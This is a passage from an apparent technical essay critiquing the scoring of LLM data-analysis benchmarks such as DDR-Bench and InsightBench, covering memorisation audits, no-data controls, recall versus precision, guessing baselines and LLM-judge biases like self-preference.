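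Benchmarks for web research have a related problem, because an agent may find the article the researchers took the answers from. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), DeepResearch Bench II gives a score of −1 to any item whose supporting sentence cites a blocked source article. This penalty only works when the agent cites the article, so it misses facts the model learned in training.

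### The audit of 1,850 insights

Liu and colleagues tried to measure how often models rely on memory. They sampled 1,850 insights from ten models and paired each with everything the model had used to write it: the system prompt, its reasoning, its tool calls and the results. Annotators looked for correct facts that nobody could infer from those inputs. The table gives the percentage of insights that contained such a fact.

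| Model | MIMIC-IV | 10-K | GLOBEM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 5.26 | 7.95 | 3.85 | 5.69 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 9.09 | 7.69 | 0.00 | 5.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.15 | 4.98 | 1.11 | 4.08 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.00 | 5.56 | 5.71 | 3.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.00 | 5.30 | 0.00 | 1.77 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.00 | 3.33 | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.38 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
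| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.00 | 1.82 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

Liu and colleagues write that the rate is zero for most models and below 5% for the rest, but their table contradicts this. Eight of the 30 rates are above 5%, as are the averages for MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3-Next. No model has a rate of zero on all three databases, and only GPT-5.2 has a rate of zero on company filings.

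The rates are still fairly low, but imprecise. If the sample was spread evenly, each rate comes from about 62 insights. Finding no cases among 62 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of nearly 5%.

A bigger problem is that the annotators treated the model's own reasoning as an input. If a model recalls the tax rulings in its reasoning and then repeats them in an insight, the insight follows from the inputs, so the audit would miss it. Qwen3-Next averaged about one reasoning token per turn on company filings, and it has the highest rate there. This is consistent with the audit missing more recalled facts when models reason at length, but a single model is very weak evidence.

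It is also hard to estimate the effect on the score from these rates. If an agent writes 40 insights about a company and 5% are recalled, that makes two recalled insights. A company has about 8.5 checklist items on average, so those two insights could raise its score by more than 20 percentage points if they supported two items, or leave it unchanged if they supported none. Liu and colleagues think the effect is minimal, because many of the recalled facts were small details. In the hospital data, for example, some queries returned only part of a medication list, and models filled in other drugs that doctors commonly prescribe for the diagnosis. To measure the effect, annotators would have to audit the insights that earned credit, rather than a random sample of all insights.

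Liu and colleagues also compared each model's rate with its accuracy. The correlation was 0.125 on 10-K, 0.056 on MIMIC-IV and −0.046 on GLOBEM. The p-values for 10-K and MIMIC-IV appear to be swapped, but neither correlation is close to significant. On the *DDR-Bench* project page, they take the weak correlations as a sign of "robustness against metric inflation via memorization".

Ten models are too few to show that. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation r across n models is tanh(atanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)). For r = 0.125 and n = 10, it runs from −0.55 to 0.70, so the data are compatible with a strong positive relationship, a fairly strong negative one, or none. Even a correlation of zero across a thousand models wouldn't rule out inflation, because if memory added ten points to every model's score, the correlation wouldn't change.

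### Writing findings without the data

A more direct test is to withhold the data. A report that a model writes from little more than a company's name can reveal which items are guessable, and it could also serve as a control for the whole benchmark. Researchers would run it through the same checker, and its score would show how much credit a model can get without any analysis. This would take little compute, since each report needs one call instead of dozens of turns. Liu and colleagues report no such control, and there seems to be no published result for one on DDR-Bench.

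Researchers have run this kind of control, without the data, on benchmarks that set a question or goal. *DiscoveryBench* (2024), which tests whether agents can rediscover findings from published research, includes a baseline in which the model guesses from the goal and a description of the dataset. Llama-3-70B scored 11.5 out of 100 this way and between 11.5 and 13.5 with the data, excluding a setup that gave the agent feedback from its own score. GPT-4o scored about 15 with the data and 0 without it, but it had refused to guess, so the 0 is little evidence of what it remembered. In a control for DDR-Bench, the prompt would have to say explicitly that guessing is allowed.

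In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on three benchmarks without giving them the data files. Accuracy fell by 86.8% on DAEval, as it should if the questions depend on the data. It fell by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData, a set of statistical and causal questions. Some of the remaining accuracy on QRData may come from lucky guesses, because it includes multiple-choice questions. Nie and colleagues now drop any question that at least three of the five models answer correctly without the files. The same rule would work for checklist items.

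A high score without data wouldn't prove that a model had memorised the company's reports, because the score could also come from general knowledge of how utilities work. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) makes the same point about search agents, which it tests with their search tools switched off. Correct answers in that test can't come from searching, but they may not come from memorisation either. The results also show why total scores can mislead. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without tools and gained 28.5 points from searching, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 20.4 without tools and gained 49.4 points.

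For DDR-Bench, one would need to compare the two runs item by item. Suppose an agent supports 60% of a company's items when it has the data and 25% when it doesn't, and the 25% all fall within the 60%. The remaining 35 percentage points probably come from the data. The 25% could come from the data or from memory, because the agent may find something in the tables that it could also have recalled.

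The control would probably matter most on 10-K. On MIMIC-IV, the model could learn almost nothing from a patient number, so it could score only on items that are easy to guess. On GLOBEM, the result would mainly show how well GPT-5 mini does when the insights are empty.

But some recall may happen only after a model has seen part of the data, as when models filled in the missing drugs. A run with no data would miss this. For company filings, researchers could also replace the company's name with a code, leave the figures in place and see how far the score falls, though a model might still recognise Phillips 66 from its 2024 revenue of $143.153 billion.

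## How verdicts become a score

Liu and colleagues score an agent by its recall, the fraction of checklist items labeled "correct". Items labeled "incorrect" or "insufficient" count as zero.

### Averaging over items or over entities

There are two obvious ways to combine the results from many checklists. Suppose an agent's findings support 3 of 4 items for one patient and 4 of 16 for another. The entity average weights each patient equally, giving (75% + 25%) / 2 = 50%. The item average weights each item equally, giving (3 + 4) / (4 + 16) = 35%.

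In general, if entity i has nᵢ items and the findings support cᵢ of them, then for N entities:

entity average = (1 / N) × Σ (cᵢ / nᵢ)

item average = Σ cᵢ / Σ nᵢ

The item average and the entity average differ only if recall varies with the length of the checklist. If n is the number of items on an entity's checklist and r is the recall on that entity, the item average equals the entity average plus Cov(n, r) / mean(n). In the example, the checklists have 10 items on average and the covariance is −1.5, so the item average is 15 percentage points lower than the entity average.

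In DDR-Bench the two averages are much closer. The clearest gap is on MIMIC-IV, where the entity average is higher for every model, usually by one or two points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's per-turn insights score 36.07% by entity and 34.37% by item. So patients with long checklists were somewhat harder, perhaps because their medical histories were more complicated. The entity average seems the more natural main score for someone who wants to know how an agent will do on the next patient, but it gives a lot of weight to each item on a short list.

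Liu and colleagues calculate both averages for the per-turn insights and for the final reports on each of the three databases, which gives twelve numbers. The overall score is their unweighted mean. Claude Sonnet 4.5's twelve numbers sum to 572.7, and dividing by twelve gives the published score of 47.73.

Every verdict enters the overall score twice, once through each average. Each database makes up a third of the score, so one of GLOBEM's 435 items counts almost twice as much as one of 10-K's 849. Half of the score comes from per-turn insights, which a user who reads only the final report would never see.

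### What the score ignores

Suppose one agent writes that the woman's cancer began in her ovary and spread to her stomach, when it actually began in her stomach and spread to her ovary. Another agent doesn't mention cancer at all. Both get zero for the item on her main cancer diagnosis, although a doctor would much rather have the second report.

This would be easy to fix, because the checker already labels the two cases differently. Researchers could report the share of contradicted items next to recall, or subtract a penalty:

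score = (correct − λ × incorrect) / items

With a penalty of λ = 0.5 per incorrect item, an agent with 4 correct and 3 incorrect items out of 10 would score 25%, while one with 4 correct and none incorrect would score 40%. Choosing λ is difficult because the harm from a wrong statement depends on who will act on it.

False claims about things not on the checklist are harder to deal with, because the checker never assesses them. In the earlier hypothetical example, the agent made 20 claims, 18 of them correct, and supported 4 of 10 checklist items. Suppose a second agent makes 60 claims about the same patient, gets half of them wrong, and supports 5 items. Its recall is higher, 50% against 40%, even though a reader would have to sort through 30 false claims.

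Writing more also has little downside. An extra insight can supply the missing support for an item, and it lowers recall only if it contradicts an earlier finding or distracts the checker. In Liu and colleagues' results, recall from per-turn insights generally climbs as a run goes on and then levels off. A benchmark of exploration should show some of this rise, since an agent that looks at more data should find more. But recall alone can't distinguish a thorough agent from one that guesses a lot.

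Whether longer reasoning appears to help a model can depend on which output is graded. When Liu and colleagues let Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B reason at greater length in each turn, its average run on company filings shortened from about 28 turns to 12. Recall from its per-turn insights fell from 45.6% to 36.4%, probably because shorter runs produce fewer insights for the checker to search, while recall from its final reports rose from 31.1% to 37.3%. On the other two databases, where the runs shortened less, neither score changed by more than about 1.4 points.

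### Precision, weights and penalties

The usual remedy for an agent that writes too much is to measure precision as well as recall and combine them in an F1 score, as CLEAR does. The agent with 20 claims has a precision of 90% and a recall of 40%, so its F1 is 55%. The agent with 60 claims has 50% for both, so its F1 is 50%, and it now ranks below the first agent despite its higher recall. However, someone would have to check all 80 claims against the patient's records to measure precision.

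Zhu and colleagues avoid that work in InsightEval by comparing the agent's claims only with the reference insights. A language model rates how similar two insights are, and the ratings go into two averages:

recall = the mean, over the listed insights, of each one's best similarity to any of the agent's insights

precision = the mean, over the agent's insights, of each one's best similarity to any listed insight

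They introduced precision because InsightBench's scoring ignored erroneous insights. The highest F1 in their tests was 0.59, with a recall of 0.55 and a precision of 0.63. It came from AgentPoirot, which Sahu and colleagues had built for InsightBench, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This kind of precision measures how well an agent's claims match the list, not whether they are true. If only 4 of the first agent's 20 claims match a listed insight, and the others have no similarity to one, its precision is 20% even though 90% of its claims are correct. A true but unlisted insight lowers precision as much as an invented one. Repetition doesn't lower precision. An agent that states one of ten listed insights in ten different ways gets 100% precision, although its recall is 10% and its F1 is only 18%.

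Zhu and colleagues argue for F1 partly because it came closer than recall to the scores that ten human experts gave on a sample of 30 datasets. But F1 was also higher than recall for every agent, so if the experts graded more generously than the language models, any measure with higher scores would have come closer. A more informative test would be whether F1 ranks agents in the same order as the experts do.

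Another option is to attach points to each item, including negative points for mistakes. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, did this for 101 research requests, such as whether social media has been good or bad for society. Human experts wrote 2,593 criteria and gave each a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria with weights of 4 or 5, positive or negative, are mandatory, and the rest are optional. The score is

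score = Σ (weight × verdict) / Σ (positive weights)

where the verdict is 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it does so partially, and 0 if it doesn't. In their example, a report on social media earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society. It misses 3 points for leaving out government responses. It also partially meets a criterion worth −4, for sweeping statements about mental health without citations, and so loses 2 points. Its score is (5 + 0 − 2) / 8 = 37.5%.

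Sharma and colleagues also tried a version without partial credit, in which "partially satisfied" counts as "not satisfied". A report then gets no credit for a good quality it only partly shows, but also no penalty for a bad one. The report on social media no longer loses its 2 points, and its score rises to 62.5%. The overall scores of the three systems they tested fell, however. The best, Google's Gemini Deep Research, scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it.

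Language models agreed with human graders much better without partial credit. Their macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) was 0.72 to 0.76 without it and 0.53 to 0.57 with it. Some of this difference is expected, because two labels are easier to agree on than three. Still, it is a reason to split a compound item into several rather than award half marks for it.

DDR-Bench would benefit from weights. It currently gives as much credit for finding that the cancer patient is female as for finding which cancer she has, and overlapping items act as hidden weights. Sharma and colleagues also note that an overall score of 60% could mean either that a report has dangerous gaps or that it merely lacks polish, and separating mandatory from optional criteria helps to tell which. Penalties would help less. An expert could add a negative item for placing the cancer's origin in the ovary,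 since that mistake is easy to foresee, but nobody can write one for every false statement an agent might make.

The score also depends on how missing information is counted. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, lets users choose what happens when a model can't assess a criterion. Options include counting it as zero and skipping it, which removes it from the denominator. If DDR-Bench skipped items labeled "insufficient", an agent could score 100% by supporting one item and saying nothing about the other nine, so zero is the right choice for recall. But the score that skips these items, correct / (correct + incorrect), would be a useful second number. It measures the precision of the agent's findings on the listed facts and needs no new annotation. An agent with 4 correct and 3 incorrect items would get 57%.

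None of these formulas makes scores comparable across different checkers. Rao and Callison-Burch regraded the reports of three research systems against 931 weighted yes-or-no criteria from an existing benchmark. OpenAI's system got 62.0% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its reports and 77.1% when Gemini 3 Flash did, although the reports, criteria and weights were the same.

### The early-2026 results

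Liu and colleagues published these results in February 2026, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows eight of the 22 models. Every column except the first gives recall from final reports, averaged over items.

| Model | Overall score | MIMIC-IV | 10-K | GLOBEM | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.73 | 32.95 | 61.25 | 38.85 | 44.35 |
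| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.80 | 28.29 | 38.16 | 38.62 | 35.02 |
| GLM-4.6 | 37.52 | 24.42 | 36.16 | 37.70 | 32.76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.09 | 30.49 | 41.22 | 38.39 | 36.70 |
| Kimi K2 | 36.42 | 28.68 | 31.10 | 37.01 | 32.26 |
| GPT-5.1 | 36.27 | 33.59 | 44.76 | 35.63 | 37.99 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34.61 | 26.36 | 36.77 | 31.72 | 31.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.65 | 19.51 | 21.08 | 36.78 | 25.79 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model to score above 40% overall, and it led GPT-5.2 by more than ten points. Most of that lead came from company filings. On the hospital and wearable data alone, its lead was about three points, averaged over items and over both kinds of output.

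The ranking below first place depends heavily on whether per-turn insights count. GPT-5.1 comes sixth overall but second on final reports, where it beats Claude by five items on MIMIC-IV. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 rank lower on final reports than overall, because their final reports on company filings left out much of what their per-turn insights contained. I think the final reports are the fairer comparison, since a model can't improve its score on them just by taking more turns.

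Liu and colleagues annotated 206 failed items by hand, drawn from all models and databases. They attributed 58% of the failures to insufficient exploration. In some of these, the agent stopped before looking at the necessary tables, and in others it found the right data but didn't follow up with a more complex query. Most of the remaining failures came later in the process, for example when agents reported statistics without interpreting them or left a finding out of the final report. Stronger models often claimed more than the data supported, while weaker ones struggled with missing data.

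With 206 items, the 95% margin of error on the 58% is about seven points, so exploration was probably the main problem. But the 58% is an average over 22 models, and roughly nine items per model is far too few to tell how any particular model fails. The unused labels could help here too, because an agent that never looked at the right table should mostly get "insufficient", while one that misread a trend should get "incorrect". Publishing both rates for every model would give a rough diagnosis based on thousands of verdicts.

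### Newer models on company filings

*EvoOntology*, from September 2026, includes newer 10-K results. The researchers ran six models without their add-on, as plain agents that alternate between reasoning and calling a tool. The results are entity averages, and the last column is the mean of the other two.

| Model | Final report | Per-turn insights | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (early 2026) | 60.6 | 77.6 | 69.1 |
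| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2 | 60.6 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.3 | 26.2 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 14.3 | 16.4 | 15.4 |

The best mean result rose by only about four points. The final reports improved far more, from 60.6% to 73.0%, while the best per-turn result fell slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's report scored 17 points lower than its per-turn insights, while Claude Opus 4.8's scored one point lower. The final reports from OpenAI's models improved even more, from 41% of items supported with GPT-5.2 to 68.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

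The comparison with the early 2026 results isn't exact because no model appears in both sets, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from the setup. One reason to suspect the setup is that Qwen3.5-Flash's per-turn insights scored 16.4%, while those of the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, also a small model, scored 42.4% in Liu and colleagues' results. Qwen3.5-Flash may just be weak at this task, but rerunning one of the original 22 models would settle whether the conditions match.

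Using plain agents here helps because an agent's design can change its score a lot. When Liu and colleagues put GPT-5 mini into a system of several cooperating agents, the score on MIMIC-IV fell from 28.8% to 12.7%. Adding a planning step raised the score on 10-K from 46.4% to 49.8% but lowered it on the other two databases.

There seem to be no later plain-agent results on 10-K, and no results for these newer models on MIMIC-IV or GLOBEM. So 73.5% is probably lower than what the best models could now score on filings, and it doesn't show how well they would do on hospital records.

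### How much of the GLOBEM score is guessing

The 22 models' item averages on GLOBEM range from 21.6% to 41.6%, all within about 12 points of the 33% expected from random guessing.

Some of the differences are within sampling error. For a score p on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). With p = 1/3 and n = 435, that is 2.3 percentage points, so 95% of random guessers would score between about 29% and 38%. Only the final reports of Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored above that range, all with less than 39%.

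The items probably aren't independent, though. Rao and Callison-Burch don't treat several verdicts on one student's answer as separate evidence, and the same caution applies here. If the insights make a person sound distressed, GPT-5 mini will tend to choose "worse" for depression, anxiety and social life alike, and get them right or wrong together. The earlier correction for overlapping items then multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items per person and ρ is the correlation between them. GLOBEM has about 4.8 items per person, so an illustrative ρ of 0.2 would raise the standard error to 3.0 points and the upper limit to about 39%. None of the final reports exceeds that limit. The per-turn insights of GLM-4.6 (41.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (40.2%) would still exceed it, but they are the two best results out of 22.

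A third is also the wrong baseline if some answers are more common than others. A program that always gives the most common answer scores that answer's share, which can't be less than a third and is probably more. If 42% of the answers were "better", this program would beat every model without looking at any data. Liu and colleagues don't report the share, though anyone with access to the data could count the answers in minutes. In the one GLOBEM checklist they print, two of the five answers are "improved" and two are "worsened", so always giving either one would score 40%, but five items are far too few to estimate the share in the full set.

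One of the lowest scores, 21.6%, is about five standard errors below random guessing, which is very unlikely to be bad luck. Weak agents may write insights with no clear trend, so that GPT-5 mini defaults to "about the same". If so, their scores would be close to the share of questions for which that answer is correct, which would be about 22%. The other two answers would split the remaining 78%, so always giving the more common of them would score at least 39%, roughly what the best models score. This is speculative, and the low scores might instead come from answers in a format that the program couldn't match. But until someone publishes how often each answer is correct, I don't think the GLOBEM results show that any model can infer changes in mental health from wearable data.

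Guessing also inflates the overall score. GLOBEM makes up a third of that score, so an agent that guessed on GLOBEM and found nothing on the other two databases would score about 11% overall. The weakest of the 22 models scored 12.3%. A standard correction is (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the raw score and c is the guessing baseline. With c = 1/3, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 38.85% becomes 8.3%, and a higher baseline would lower it further.

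### Similarity scores on InsightBench

Sahu and colleagues score InsightBench by similarity instead of support. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, rates how well each of the agent's insights matches each reference insight. The agent's insight score, from 0 to 1, is the average of the best ratings for each reference insight. The model also compares the agent's summary with the reference summary to give a second score.

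A score of 0.6 is hard to interpret because it could mean that the agent found six of ten insights exactly and missed the rest, or that it wrote something vaguely related to all ten. Suppose the reference insight is that IT faults take longer to fix every month, and the agent writes that some faults take much longer to fix than others. The sentences share a topic and most of their words, so a similarity rating might well give partial credit. A checker would have to answer "insufficient", because the agent's sentence gives no evidence of a trend over time.

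Recent models appear to have made little progress on this measure. The first column of numbers is the insight score multiplied by 100, and the last column is the mean of the other two.

| Agent and model | Insights | Summary | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoirot, GPT-4o (2024) | 60.0 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| Plain agent, Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9 | 49.9 | 52.4 |
| Plain agent, Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.3 | 51.3 | 52.3 |
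| Plain agent, GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.6 | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| Plain agent, GPT-5.5 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 50.3 |

The four newer results come from *EvoOntology*. It seems unlikely that models two years newer are no better at analysing a 500-row table, especially when their 10-K results have improved so much. *EvoOntology* notes that the insight score saturates once an answer matches the short reference finding, but uses this only to explain why its add-on helps less on InsightBench than on 10-K. Saturation may also hide progress between models, and so may the faulty reference insights, which no agent can match properly.

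The agents also differ in design. AgentPoirot asks three broad questions about a dataset and four follow-ups to each, and answers all of them, so it always produces 15 insights. Since only the best match counts, this gives it an advantage over an agent that writes fewer. The newer models do worse than GPT-4o on insights but better on summaries, which the mean doesn't show. The number of attempts could explain this, since each agent gets only one attempt at a summary.

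The goal in the prompt affects the score even more. When Sahu and colleagues replaced the specific goals with a general request to find interesting insights, AgentPoirot's insight score with GPT-4o fell from 0.60 to 0.40. This drop is larger than any difference between models in the table.

In *CIPHER*, a study from Amazon Web Services, Heuillet and Peddiraju (2026) replaced similarity scores on InsightBench with a count of the insights an agent retrieves, because they found similarity scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 gives a yes or no for each of 428 reference insights, and the score is the percentage marked yes, so one percentage point means about four more insights. This measure is similar to DDR-Bench's item average, and neither penalizes wrong or extra insights.

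With Claude Haiku 4.5, Heuillet and Peddiraju's own agent retrieved 55.1% of the insights and AgentPoirot retrieved 54.1%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, AgentPoirot led 49.8% to 48.6%. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The percentages measure something different from the older similarity scores, even though they look similar. Heuillet and Peddiraju also gave the agents the benchmark's exploratory questions. In one task, the agent is told to examine warranty periods and costs by computer model and then provide five insights, which leaves much less for it to discover.

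When a task asks for a fixed number of insights, an agent has to choose which of its findings to include, so running more analyses does not necessarily raise its score. CIPHER carries out several analysis plans in parallel and merges the results into one answer. Going from three plans to five with Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 40% more input tokens, but in the basic configurations the average score rose or fell by less than a point. Limiting the number of claims in DDR-Bench's final reports would have a similar effect and would make a long list of guesses a much less attractive strategy.

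## What a checker removes and what it leaves

LLM judges have several known faults. They may prefer whichever of two answers comes first, give higher marks to longer answers, favour text their own model wrote, and score the same work differently on different runs. These faults have different causes, so asking a narrower question, such as whether a report supports one stated fact, fixes only some of them.

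### Order, length and repeated grading

The order of the answers affects a judge most when it compares two side by side. Zheng and colleagues described this position bias in 2023, along with a bias towards longer answers, and researchers now routinely control for position. For example, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges make every comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time, and recorded a tie if the winner changed. A checker removes position bias because it reads only one agent's findings at a time.

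The checker still reads the findings in some order, though. After a run of fifty turns, the checker in DDR-Bench may have to find one relevant sentence among dozens of per-turn insights, and it might miss a sentence in the middle more often than one at the end. Liu and colleagues report no test of this. Shuffling the insights and checking them again would be an easy test, and a fair one, because the model writes each insight without seeing the earlier turns.

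A checker only reduces the advantage of length. Padding that supports no listed fact earns nothing, whereas an LLM judge might score it as thoroughness. But scoring on recall alone still rewards an agent for writing more, even if the checker has no bias toward long reports.

Judges can also let one quality influence their rating of another, which psychologists call a halo effect. For instance, they may give a well-formatted report a higher mark for accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend scoring each criterion separately to reduce this risk. Unlike a single overall mark, separate verdicts also let researchers measure how reliably graders apply each criterion and rewrite the criteria that cause disagreement.

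Scores vary less between runs of the same judge than between judges. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each grade 40 student projects three times, on 17 categories worth 45 points in total. When the same model regraded a project, its marks had a standard deviation of less than one point. But Claude gave the projects 25.4 points on average, and GPT-5.2 gave them 20.3. The two mostly agreed on which projects were better (correlation 0.85), so changing the judge would affect a ranking less than it would affect which projects pass a fixed mark. In the main experiment, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, projects by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 averaged 38 and 37 points, just above the 36 that separates an A− from a B+. A judge as strict as GPT-5.2 might have put both below 36.

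Yes-or-no questions remove one source of this gap, because graders no longer have to decide whether a decent introduction deserves a 2 or a 3. They still have to decide how much evidence is enough for a yes, and models differ on that. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, uses yes-or-no criteria, and its original grader is GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of medical language models, used Google's Gemma-4-31B instead. With that grader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark than OpenAI had reported, 11.6 points higher on the hard subset, and 6.4 points lower on the consensus subset. Some of this may come from differences in the answers rather than in the grading. But because the scores were higher on one subset and lower on the other, subtracting a constant would not correct them.

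A stored answer should narrow the gap further, because "metastatic gastric adenocarcinoma" leaves a grader less room for leniency than a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly". How much this helps in DDR-Bench is unknown, because Liu and colleagues report scores from only one checker.

### Preference for a model's own writing

Pombal and colleagues wanted to know whether models still favour their own work when the criteria are objective. They had twelve models answer the same prompts and then grade one another's answers as well as their own, one yes-or-no criterion at a time. They took criteria from two benchmarks where a program can establish the right verdict. In IFEval, the criteria are instructions such as "no commas". In LiveCodeBench, each criterion is whether the code passes a particular test. The researchers then looked only at criteria that an answer had failed:

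self-preference ratio = share of its own failures a model wrongly passes / share of unrelated models' failures it wrongly passes

If a model passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. If it passes both at the same rate, the ratio is 1.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but none exceeded 1.5 and only two were statistically distinguishable from 1. On LiveCodeBench, some models had much higher ratios, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly overall, so this ratio may involve fairly few wrong verdicts. Models that program better also make subtler mistakes, which could inflate the ratio. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how hard they were to grade, and GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. This is probably because a model that misses a bug while writing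 code is likely to miss it again while grading.

Fact items should reduce self-preference, because the checker is given the right answer. Suppose GPT-5 mini, working as an agent, concludes that the woman's cancer began in her ovary, but the stored answer is her stomach. When GPT-5 mini later checks that finding, it only needs to notice that the two organs differ, without working out where the cancer began. Vague findings leave more room for self-preference, since a model may read more into phrasing it would have used itself.

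On HealthBench, where many criteria call for judgement, self-preference was large enough to affect rankings. Pombal and colleagues compared each model's scores with the majority verdict of five large models, after correcting for how generous the model was overall. GPT-5 gave its own answers a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The two Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. The bias was weaker for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify, than for themes such as communication and emergency referrals. This suggests that the bias would be relatively weak for fact items, although Pombal and colleagues didn't test criteria that come with a stored answer.

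A majority vote of models from five developers reduced self-preference on IFEval without eliminating it, and the vote was at least as accurate as its members. Dropping the criteria on which models disagreed also helped, but having the models reason for longer didn't.

Hughes and Alexander worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would favour Claude Opus 4.6, so they compared its grades on the 40 student projects with those of GPT-5.2 and of people. Agreement on these projects is reassuring about grading in general, but it is very little evidence of whether Claude favours work by Claude, because students wrote the projects.

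### How stable DDR-Bench's checker is

Liu and colleagues tested their checker by running the evaluation five times on a random sample of about 10% of the data, drawn across models and databases. They also labeled some runs on the hospital records and company filings by hand and compared their labels with the checker's. The first three columns of numbers are recall in percent.

| Database and output | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Coefficient of variation | Macro F1 |
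|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, per-turn insights | 16.97 | 17.88 | 17.39 | 2.64% | 89.88% |
| MIMIC-IV, final report | 15.00 | 16.47 | 15.47 | 3.71% | 93.97% |
| 10-K, per-turn insights | 31.18 | 34.05 | 33.05 | 3.38% | 92.03% |
| 10-K, final report | 13.62 | 15.05 | 14.27 | 4.49% | 90.05% |
| GLOBEM, per-turn insights | 27.27 | 28.79 | 27.88 | 2.98% | none |
| GLOBEM, final report | 26.52 | 28.03 | 27.42 | 2.31% | none |

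The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the five scores divided by their mean. For final reports on company filings, the standard deviation was 0.64 percentage points and the mean was 14.27, which gives 4.49%. Measured in percentage points, scores for per-turn insights on filings varied most, with a standard deviation of 1.12. By either measure, scores varied between repeat runs by much less than the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other models. Full benchmark scores would vary even less, because random errors tend to cancel out over more items.

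A total score can stay stable even when individual verdicts change. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, Qwen3.8-27B graded the same answers three times. Any two gradings agreed on only 92% to 94% of the individual criteria, yet the model's overall agreement with physicians barely changed, from 0.845 to 0.852. If 70 out of 1,000 verdicts flip between two runs and each flip is as likely to raise the total as to lower it, the total will typically change by about √70, or 8 items, which is less than one percentage point. This instability is acceptable for ranking agents, but less so for finding out why an agent failed a particular item or studying which items are hard. Liu and colleagues don't report how often individual verdicts changed.

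The sample also seems to contain more weak reports than the benchmark as a whole. Final reports on filings scored 14% in the sample, while the average across all 22 models is about 23%. The figures for per-turn insights are much closer, at 33% and 35%. Strong agents write more findings that come close to a listed fact, and those are probably the hardest to check, so repeating the test on the best models alone would be useful.

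### How often people agree with it

Macro F1 measures how well the checker's labels match the human ones. It averages the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one, which matters because most items fail. If people label 150 of 1,000 items as supported, a checker that labels every item "not supported" is right 85% of the time, but its macro F1 is 46%.

A checker with a macro F1 of 90% can still make a fair number of mistakes. Suppose it passes 125 of those 150 supported items and wrongly passes 25 of the other 850. Its F1 is 83% for "supported" and 97% for "not supported", so its macro F1 is 90%. Only 50 of its 1,000 verdicts are wrong, but one in six supported facts got no credit, and one in six credits was undeserved. The errors cancel out here, so recall is exactly right. If most of them went in one direction, recall would be off by several points.

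Liu and colleagues found two main kinds of error. In the more common kind, the checker was too strict about numbers. It rejected insights that described a fact correctly but left out specific values, even though the agent had retrieved them. For example, an agent might write that a company's debt has grown much faster than its revenue, when the checklist item concerns rising debt. A checker that requires the amounts will fail the agent for an omission that few readers would mind. These errors bias recall downward, more so for agents that write in general terms than for agents that fill their reports with figures.

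Liu and colleagues say the numbers are missing because they told the models to describe phenomena rather than list figures. But their printed prompt for per-turn insights includes the instruction "Keep all the data or statistics needed", which is close to the opposite. Their ten sample answers about American Electric Power also contain no figures apart from years, so for items like these, a checker that requires amounts requires more than the stored answer contains. One fix would be to mark each item with the values, if any, that a finding must include.

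In the second kind of error, which was rare, the checker reasoned correctly but gave the wrong verdict. For example, it might state that an insight describes stomach cancer spreading to the ovary and that this matches the answer, yet still return "insufficient". Running the check three times and taking the majority verdict should catch many of these errors, since they are unlikely to recur every time. It wouldn't correct the checker's strictness about numbers, which is consistent across runs.

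Liu and colleagues made no human comparison for GLOBEM. They consider it unnecessary because a program checks GPT-5 mini's answer against the survey result, but the program doesn't test whether GPT-5 mini read the insights correctly.

### What the HealthBench tests add

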